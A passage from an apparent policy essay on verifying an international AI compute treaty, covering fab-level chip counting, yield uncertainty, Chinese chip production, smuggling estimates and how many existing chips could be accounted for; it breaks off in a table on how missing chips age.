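The estimate also assumes that the cheat wants a frontier model. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute a hundredfold, the cheat would need only 0.05–0.1% of the world's devices instead of 5–10%, and secrecy would seem less far-fetched. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, has pooled devices on a large scale, though publicly. It once reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the 5,000 H100s in the worked example would achieve at 40% utilisation. MIRI likewise judges that most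 ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards are currently too weak to need monitoring, but that states will have to change the definition as algorithms improve.

### The moving frontier

Everything so far suggests that the significant quantity is small and shrinking. But the leading developers are also using far more compute each year, which is a reason to worry less about a small secret project. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which whoever has the most chips still gets the best model if everyone has access to the same improvements. An agreement concerned only with the most capable AI at any given time could then concentrate on the largest owners of compute.

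The gap between a small hidden project and the frontier is already large. The largest datacenter Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, so 5,000 hidden chips would be less than 1% of that one site. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A small project could still catch up through a radically better design, but a contributor to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that such breakthroughs have been rare at far below frontier levels of compute.

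I think this argument holds for rivalry between governments but is much weaker for the dangers of AI itself. A government that fears falling behind can reasonably ignore a secret project with 1% of its compute. But if the fear is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could escape human control, it matters little that better models exist elsewhere. The risk then depends on whether the project has enough compute to reach the dangerous capability, and the amount needed is falling.

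A strict treaty would also stop the frontier from moving. If it froze legal training at Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater would at first need about 80,000 H100s to train an equally capable model in 180 days. If the treaty also held software progress to the 50% a year that Rahman assumes, that number would fall to about 36,000 after two years and 10,500 after five. If software kept improving threefold a year, the cheater would need only about 330 chips after five years, which would fit in a few racks.

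## Can chips be counted where they are made?

A state can build up a hidden stock of AI chips by holding back chips it already owns or by taking new ones from the factory. New chips are easier to count because they come out of a few buildings before they spread to datacenters around the world. Inspectors at the factory would have to establish how many working chips came from the wafers that went in, and where each chip went.

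### From design to server

An AI chip begins as a set of design files. Four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) design most of the world's AI chips, and Huawei leads in China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will produce 5.9 million in 2026. Its estimates for Huawei are 800,000 and 1.5 million. Inspectors can't count chips at a design office, but they can compare the designer's sales records with the factory's figures.

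A fab prints the design onto wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. The lithography machine, its most important tool, uses light to project the pattern of each layer onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, ships a few dozen a year. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. A fab can still print fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and costs more. Both kinds of machine can print phone chips as well as AI chips, so inspectors could use a list of machines to work out where an advanced fab could be, but not how many AI chips it makes.

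A finished wafer holds dozens of identical rectangles of circuitry called dies. A packaging plant mounts the working dies on a silicon base, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the processor with data. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan, and Dell and Supermicro in the United States, then build the packaged chips into servers. Inspectors could check that the chips had arrived at these factories, but by then the chips are already spreading out among many factories and customers.

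The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the three steps where a count would be most useful. The last column shows how much of each step's output went to AI chips from the four American designers in 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Volume | Share used for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication, 5 nm generation and finer | TSMC, about 90% of world capacity | 3.4 million TSMC wafers in 2025 | About 10% of TSMC's output |
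| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion of sales in 2025, up from $18 billion in 2024 | About 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025; 90,000–110,000 forecast for the end of 2026 | About 87% |

Packaging is the best single place to count, because nearly everything on the line is an AI chip and each one leaves as a complete unit. A count has to begin at fabrication, but inspectors there would mostly see other products. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined.

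### Meters, cameras and a material balance

Baker describes how inspectors could check a declared fab, mostly by adapting nuclear methods. If the operator declared its machines honestly but understated their output, inspectors could detect this with meters on the machines or their power supply, records of the materials the fab buys, and a permanent watch on its exits. If the operator installed secret machines, inspectors could find hidden rooms by comparing the building with its plans, and look for undeclared purchases from machine makers. Baker presents this scheme to show that each check has a working precedent, not to recommend it as a policy. Shavit also suggests continuous video of key machines.

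The meters would count wafer starts, meaning the wafers that enter production. Each design needs a fixed number of lithography exposures per wafer, so the machines' logs would provide a second count. Inspectors would then draw up a material balance for each period:

dies in process at the start + dies on new wafers = good dies shipped + rejected dies + dies in process at the end + dies unaccounted for

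Nuclear inspectors use a similar equation for plutonium and uranium. If the operator is honest and every measurement is perfect, the last term is zero.

Unfinished dies are a large item in this balance. The technology site Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Huawei processors, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month would have 80,000 unfinished wafers at SMIC's pace and 30,000 at TSMC's. Finished chips accumulate too, and Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. An inspector who compared only wafers used with chips sold would have wrongly counted those chips as missing.

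### How uncertain yield can hide chips

Some dies on every wafer don't work, and the share that do is called the yield. Only the operator knows it precisely. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and a die of area A escapes them all with probability

Y = e^(−A × D)

With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 51% of 665-square-millimetre dies work, compared with 67% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei's 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of the larger size. The Ascend 950 has two of the smaller size, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. Epoch AI estimates yields of 50% to 85% for the most advanced processes in general.

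Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month for a chip like the H100, about a third of what the four American designers together used at TSMC in 2025. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives 72 H100 dies per wafer. (The usual geometric formula gives about 63, which would lower the results below by an eighth. Inspectors could settle the matter by looking at a wafer.) If 75% of the dies work and 97% of those survive packaging, the fab's monthly output is

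10,000 × 72 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 524,000 chips

If the operator tells inspectors that the yield is 70%, they will expect 489,000 chips, and the operator can remove the other 35,000 without causing a discrepancy in the balance. That is seven times the 5,000 H100s that could train a GPT-4-scale model in a few months. The table shows how many chips an operator could hide with smaller and larger errors in the reported yield.

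| Error in the inspectors' yield figure | Chips that could go missing each month | Time to collect 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 700 | 7 months |
| 1 point | 7,000 | 3 weeks |
| 5 points | 35,000 | 4 days |
| 10 points | 70,000 | 2 days |

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) describes how the number of good dies varies randomly from wafer to wafer. This variation largely averages out over many wafers. If yields on individual wafers typically strayed 10 percentage points from the mean, and did so independently, the average over 10,000 wafers would typically stray by only 0.1 percentage points. An operator who consistently lies about the yield is the main danger, because averaging doesn't remove that error.

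Inspectors could check the declared yield against other products. If 100-square-millimetre phone processors from the same line have a 95% yield, the model above implies about 0.05 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, a die as large as the H100's (814 square millimetres) would have a yield of about 66%, and an operator who declared 50% would have to explain the difference. But the two products have different layouts, so the comparison could easily be wrong by several percentage points, which is enough to hide a dangerous number of chips.

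Counting the rejects would be better than estimating the yield. Fabs test dies electrically before packaging them, so inspectors could keep a copy of the results, retest a random sample of the rejects and then check that the operator destroys all the rejects. Baker proposes something similar for retired chips, with inspectors or unattended cameras watching the destruction. To hide good dies, the operator would then have to mark them as bad and smuggle them out before they were destroyed.

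However, a rejected die can still be useful. Designers build in spare parts, so a defect in one of the H100's many cores disables only that core, as *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* explains. A die with too many bad cores to sell as an H100 could still train models, so the safe rule is to treat every die as a chip until inspectors have seen it destroyed.

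### Memory and packaging as cross-checks

An operator could also print AI dies on wafers that it had declared as something else. Inspectors may not notice, because a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, acknowledges this difficulty. Very large dies stand out on a wafer, but the smaller dies used in multi-die designs are harder to tell from ordinary products. At a 70% yield, 1% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025 would have been enough for about 1.7 million H100s.

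Those dies would be of little use without memory and packaging. An H100 needs 80 gigabytes of HBM, so 1.7 million H100s would need about 136 million gigabytes. If HBM cost $15 a gigabyte, Epoch AI's cautious figure for smuggled HBM, the world bought about 2.3 billion gigabytes in 2025. The secret chips would have taken about 6% of that, and supply was so tight that other buyers would probably have noticed. Demand for packaging would be a similar warning sign. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used 98–99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the winter of 2024–25, and about 85% later in 2025, after TSMC had expanded it.

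Market totals would not expose a small diversion. Memory for 5,000 H100s comes to 400,000 gigabytes, or less than 0.02% of the year's supply. To catch a diversion of that size, inspectors would have to count memory stacks as carefully as processor dies and match each stack to a finished chip.

Cross-checks make cheating harder because a cheater has to falsify several sets of records and keep them consistent. They work best when different companies in different countries keep those records. TSMC both fabricates and packages most AI chips, so the fabrication and packaging counts are separate measurements by the same firm. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, so at least one of these companies would also have to take part in the cheating.

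### Tracking chips, then tracking machines

Shavit's 2023 proposal included counting chips at the factory. At the time, fewer than two dozen fabs in the world could make chips at 14 nm or finer, the range used for efficient AI training. An international consortium would monitor production at each fab and track every wafer to the plants that cut and package it. Those plants are less concentrated than fabs, so wafers and dies would need secure transport between sites. If any disappeared, the consortium would hold the last recorded custodian responsible. Tracking would end with the chip's final owner, whose name would go into a directory with the chip's serial number.

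This works only if the consortium knows about every fab. Shavit suggested finding new ones by monitoring the supply of lithography equipment, and Scher and Thiergart developed the idea in 2024. They wrote that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, and argued that governments could also track critical equipment such as EUV machines, "likely making it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years". They added that the method depends on nobody finding another way to make the chips, and worried that highly capable AI systems might help someone find one.

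Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. They expect that monitoring new chips, controlling transfers and halting production at any fab that inspectors can't track would be technically sufficient today. They write that covert fabs can't make frontier AI chips because the fabs needed to make them are too large and complex to build in secret.

### China's own production

Huawei's chips are a good test of the argument from EUV machines, because SMIC makes them without EUV. American export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC prints its finest layers with repeated DUV exposures. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency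 gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor built on N+3, whose transistors were more densely packed than before but still much less efficient than those of foreign rivals.

These chips are weak by Nvidia's standards, but Huawei makes a lot of them. Epoch AI converts Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips in 2026 to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. This small share is more reassuring to people worried about a race between the two countries than to inspectors, because Huawei still produces 5,000 H100e about every two days. A regime that tracked only EUV machines would miss all of this production.

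Governments could track DUV machines as well, but there are far more of them, and they also make ordinary chips. China has also begun producing its own machines of the more advanced DUV type, with limited commercial use to follow, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Foreign suppliers' sales records won't show where those machines go.

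Chinese EUV is much further off. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. The device is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Its output is 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's machines deliver hundreds, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks such announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States to relax its controls. Epoch AI also expects nothing usable before 2030.

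Memory currently limits Huawei's chip production more than lithography does. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for 1–2 million Huawei chips and will run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, chiefly CXMT. CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and is on course for 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Inspectors who began a material balance in 2025 without a full inventory of components would have missed the memory for more than a million chips.

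Huawei has also found a way around the shortage. About 750,000 of its 2026 chips probably use a slower, more common type of memory instead of HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. A cross-check based on HBM would therefore miss half of Huawei's output. The slower memory makes those chips less useful for some work, but a treaty would still have to count them.

Outsiders know even less about Chinese yields. *China AI Chips*, an overview by the consultancy ChoZan, repeats reports of 20–40% for SMIC's 7 nm process. The figures are thinly sourced, and Tom's Hardware says only that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC. About 140 Ascend 950 dies should fit on a wafer, and each processor needs two. At 10,000 wafers a month, a 20% yield would give 140,000 processors and a 40% yield 280,000, before packaging losses. Even with an exact wafer count, an inspector's low and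 high estimates would differ by 140,000 processors a month, or roughly 70,000 H100e.

### Counting with the state's consent

None of this makes Chinese chips physically harder to count than American ones, since China's industry is concentrated too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes how Chinese designers compete for the same few production lines. One of them, Cambricon, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, a target that Tom's Hardware says depends on SMIC's capacity and yields. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and finer would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Inspectors with access to SMIC, CXMT and the packaging plants could use the same meters and balances as at TSMC.

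The United States could ask for records from companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments have their own reasons to cooperate. But in China, the fabs, the memory makers and a growing share of the toolmakers are all under one government. If it wanted to hide chips, it could order them all to keep matching false records, which would make cross-checking much less useful. Inspectors would need to take their own measurements at several sites, and Beijing would have to allow it.

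China would want the same assurance about American chips. Fabs in Taiwan make most of them, and China claims Taiwan as its territory, so even deciding who signs the inspection agreement would be delicate.

Without consent, other states would have to rely on outside estimates. Even though TSMC publishes its revenue for each generation of chips, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for its 3 nm wafers in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than another research firm's. Chinese companies disclose less, so estimates for China are unlikely to be better. A 10% error in estimating Huawei's 2026 output would be 150,000 chips, or 88,000 H100e. Estimates of that quality could show whether China was building up its industry on a large scale, but they could not rule out a secret stock big enough to matter.

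*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that monitoring start at fabrication. AI chip production would stop at any facility where inspectors could not track it, including any that refused monitoring. The treaty's executive council could also cap each year's total production, so that no country could build up enough spare capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. Checking that a fab is idle is easier than counting what it makes, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking this with satellite images and electricity monitoring.

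Closing a whole fab would be very expensive, though. At TSMC, it would stop production of about nine wafers of other products for every wafer of AI chips. Closing HBM and advanced packaging lines would do much less damage to the rest of the economy, since both serve mainly AI. But it would not stop production of AI chips that use ordinary memory.

### Could a state build a secret fab?

A secret fab would not have to make many chips. At a 70% yield, 5,000 H100s take only about 100 wafers, and at a 20% yield about 360. But a fab that processes 100 wafers needs nearly the same range of equipment as one that processes 100,000. It must have lithography machines, tools for etching and depositing material, ultra-clean rooms, specialised gases, spare parts and experienced engineers. The project would also need memory and packaging, though a state could stockpile the memory, as Chinese firms did before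 the 2024 controls.

Baker proposes using national technical means and suppliers' sales records to look for secret fabs, followed by challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The fabs that Huawei is building for itself are a partial test of this approach. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that some of them were not under export controls, and The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that their capacity could rival SMIC's within a year. Outside analysts learned of these plants without any right to inspect them, but it was far less certain what the plants would produce, and how much.

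A party cheating on the treaty would therefore do better to use a known fab. It could declare that the fab makes phone or car chips and run a few hundred AI wafers among them. Inspectors who visited only declared AI production would miss this, so monitoring would have to cover every fab able to make AI chips, whatever its owner declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret fabs will become more feasible as the compute needed for a violation falls, because simpler chips from smaller plants will be good enough. They still expect the search for hidden datacenters to fail before the search for secret fabs, because a fab is larger and easier to detect. That seems right when the datacenters use existing or diverted chips. If inspectors had accounted for all of those, a state would have no chips for a hidden datacenter until it had built a secret fab.

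### Do export controls help or hurt?

Scher and Thiergart favour export controls on chipmaking equipment because they reduce the number of countries inspectors would have to work in. If only a few countries can make AI chips, an agreement also needs fewer signatures. IFP, an American think tank, recommends stronger controls on American and allied chipmaking equipment. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' AI compute without those countries' help.

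The objection is that controls push China to build a supply chain that no foreign government can see into. Chinese state media make this case with some pride. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes industry observers who say that the move to Chinese chips has become irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from customers in China. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought its next Ascend processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

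The controls have slowed China down. Epoch AI expects that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make only about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. But on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, the figure reaches 12–18 million in 2030. By then a larger share of the machines and memory would probably be Chinese, so foreign suppliers' records would be a poorer guide to what China was making.

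Export controls therefore help verification by prolonging the period in which foreign records are still informative. They may also be useful in bargaining. Shavit suggested that if the United States and China agreed on permitted uses for AI chips and could verify them, the United States might be able to lift some of its restrictions. An offer of access to foreign chips and machines in return for inspections at SMIC and CXMT would be attractive to China while it is short of both, but much less so once it can make its own.

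## How many existing chips can be accounted for?

Factory monitoring covers only chips made after it starts. When a treaty takes effect, millions of AI chips will already be in datacenters and warehouses around the world, and no public register records where they are. The parties would need a baseline, an agreed list of the chips that exist at the start. A chip missing from that list could stay hidden for years, even if inspectors tracked all later production.

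### The world stock

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100e. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a later total of 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from about 2.5 million in early 2024. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, it will reach about 55 million at the end of 2026. Nvidia's expected output of 23 million for the year makes that plausible.

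Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's AI chip revenue among the different models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. If one model brought in $30 billion at an average price of $30,000, Nvidia sold a million of them, but if the average was actually $33,000, it sold only about 909,000. Epoch AI can check its estimates against the total shipments of Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia has disclosed. Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google has mostly kept them for itself, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. The figures for Amazon's Trainium are the weakest, since they depend on indirect evidence and a handful of analysts.

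Most of these estimates have a 90% range of about 1.5-fold in either direction. Errors in separate figures partly cancel out in the world total, but a 5% error in 21.3 million would still be about a million H100e, 200 times the 5,000 hidden chips in the earlier example. The database also leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract scrapped chips. It is good enough to show who leads the industry, but a treaty would need a list of individual chips.

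Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the compute that each maker shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

| Maker | H100e shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

The shares can change quickly. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI.

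Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the stock among companies, using makers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* lists Google as the largest owner, with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022. In Epoch AI's figures, the five largest owners' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which suggests that a baseline is getting easier to compile. But inspectors can't locate a chip just from knowing its owner, because American companies often build datacenters abroad. They can't tell who uses it either, because the database credits rented chips to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. The database also puts a significant minority of the stock in a category called "Other".

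Customs records show roughly where advanced AI chips go, because nearly all of them are shipped from packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on these data, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, above its average since 2022. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. An inspector in China would therefore have to find about twice as many chips as elsewhere to account for the same amount of compute.

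### Chips smuggled into China

American export controls have already created a large group of chips that their makers can't locate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025. That would be about 3% of the world stock and a third of the compute in China. The figure excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet, which American rules generally allow.

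Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e) that prosecutors and journalists say went missing. The model lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators have detected 25% of the diverted compute, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

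The second approach uses evidence from the market inside China. Reporters have found dozens of dealers openly selling banned chips, which is legal in China. For 2024, the model assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these dealers. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

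The two medians are encouragingly close, but both depend heavily on guesses. For example, if 200,000 H100e from the known cases actually reached China, the true total would be 250,000 assuming investigators caught 80% of the trade, or 2 million assuming they caught 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates possible.

The two other public estimates come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

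| Period | Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| Through 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Through 2025 | Epoch AI | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

These estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers handled more of the newest chips.

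Half of the compute in the known cases comes from one prosecution. On 19 March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries in Taiwan and south-east Asia, and used false documents and dummy equipment to get through audits. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it only gives a figure for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers arrived there. A second American case in March 2026 involved $170 million. Dummy equipment could also fool treaty inspectors, so they would have to check that each chip is real and is the one on the list.

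The other very large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e, though some or all of them may never have gone to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may lead back to China. In December 2026 the US Justice Department charged three technology executives over an alleged chip smuggling scheme involving the company (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

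Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent 11 hours answering questions from members of Congress that month. According to a summary by the Republican majority on one of the committees, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Nvidia's records presumably contain the answer, since American investigators asked for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, but the episode shows that a maker may pay little attention to its chips after selling them. Huang had earlier denied that any diversion was taking place, but two days after the interview he told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

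Border checks have caught very little of this trade. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers that the shipper had declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). C4ADS searched trade records from 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments totaling $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips, bought as part of much larger contracts, in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes.

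Comparing two countries' trade statistics reveals far more. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Super Micro case. The Malaysian seizure was worth less than half a percent of that difference. Such a comparison can show that many chips are missing, but it can't identify any of them.

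### Rebuilding the baseline

Investigators would most naturally start with sales records, because makers know who first bought each batch of chips. That buyer was often a server manufacturer, so investigators would need its records too. They would then have a list of chips and the last known owner of each, but the list would miss resales, and the last known owner could be a front company. Chips that a maker keeps for itself never appear as sales, so Google would have to supply its installation records. Huawei's records would be as useful as Nvidia's if China shared them, but other governments would have fewer ways of checking them.

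Warranty and support records can show where a chip was after its first sale. They are probably most useful for finding chips at medium-sized companies, which depend on the maker for help. They would miss chips with expired warranties and those of large owners that do their own repairs. Smuggled chips would rarely appear, since anyone holding them has good reason not to contact the maker. Even an inspection by the maker proves little about what happens to the chips later. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

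Owners could fill many of these gaps by declaring what they have. Full and honest declarations from the five largest owners would cover 71% of the world's compute. To track 98.5%, the parties would also have to find about 95% of the rest, which is spread among smaller cloud companies, AI developers, governments, universities and Chinese firms. Declarations would miss chips if owners were careless or if a government wanted to keep a secret stock.

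Many people who hold smuggled chips want to run a business or a laboratory, not break a treaty, and they would be more likely to declare their chips if they could keep them without punishment. An amnesty would therefore help count chips that no maker could trace. It would have to come largely from the United States, since the smuggling broke American law, and it would be unpopular there. At the December hearing, the chairman of the Senate committee said of advanced chips going to China that the door "must be slammed shut". A badly designed amnesty could also encourage a last rush of smuggling, so it should cover only chips made before the parties announced it. An amnesty would not bring in chips that a government had decided to hide.

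The parties could also require owners to move their chips into a limited number of approved sites. Inspectors could then treat any AI chip found elsewhere as a violation without first identifying its owner. This would be expensive, because owners would lose computing time during the move and the approved sites would need enough power for the added chips. Small owners might prefer to sell. The requirement would also do nothing about chips that stayed in storage. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 is rated at the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Chips in storage use no power, so inspectors would have to trace them through paperwork or search warehouses.

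Combining these records would give a material balance for the whole stock:

chips sold or kept by makers = chips declared + chips destroyed + chips unaccounted for

The number destroyed is probably the weakest term. Until now, owners have had no duty to prove that they scrapped a chip. The stock in early 2024 was about 2.5 million H100e. If owners said they had since thrown away a tenth of it, inspectors would have to accept or reject claims covering 250,000 H100e, often with no physical evidence. A state could hide working chips by claiming they had been destroyed. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring owners to keep dead chips from now on, until inspectors can watch their destruction.

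### What remains after 98.5%

Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, roughly the stock at the end of 2025, and the baseline covers 98.5% of it. That would be an impressive record for an industry that has never had to keep one. The number left over would be

20,000,000 × (1 − 0.985) = 300,000 H100e

At 40% utilisation, 300,000 H100s could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about 48 days. The next table shows how much would remain untracked if the tracked share were different, both for that stock and for the 55 million H100e that may exist by the end of 2026.

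| Share tracked | Missing from 20 million | Missing from 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000,000 | 2,750,000 |
| 98.5% | 300,000 | 825,000 |
| 99.5% | 100,000 | 275,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 55,000 |

The parties would have to track 99.975% of the smaller stock, or 99.991% of the larger one, to leave only 5,000 H100e untracked. Sales records and declarations are unlikely to achieve that, even combined.

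The remainder would not all belong to one cheat, because some of the missing chips would be broken, some would be clerical errors, and the rest could be scattered among thousands of owners in many countries. But smuggling has concentrated missing chips in China. If they were spread in proportion to compute, China would have 10% of the 300,000, or 30,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled compute is more than twice the entire 300,000, so the parties would have to find more than half of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5%, even if they tracked every other chip in the world. China's government is much better placed than anyone else to find them, which makes its cooperation with the baseline especially valuable.

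To know that they had tracked 98.5%, the parties would also need to know the total to well within 1.5%. Revenue-based estimates are much less accurate than that. The total would have to come from production records, and even those would be imprecise unless the factories had kept counts of working chips, because past yields are uncertain.

### How quickly missing chips stop mattering

Missing chips age while the rest of the world keeps buying better ones. Epoch AI thinks an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years, though it calls the exact lifetime controversial and believes many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. Growth has since slowed a little, and Epoch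 AI finds the compute added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. If half of the 300,000 missing H100e fail within four and a half years, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and the failure rate is steady, about 86% of those remaining survive each year. In the third column of the table, the world stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 20 million, and in the fourth, a treaty holds it at 20 million by allowing only replacements.

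| Years after the baseline | Missing H100e still working | Share of a growing stock | Share of a fixed stock | Equivalent for a fixed task, with better software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 257,000 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 386,000 |
| 2 | 220,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 496,000 |
| 3 | 189,000 | 0.06% | 0.9% | 638,000 |

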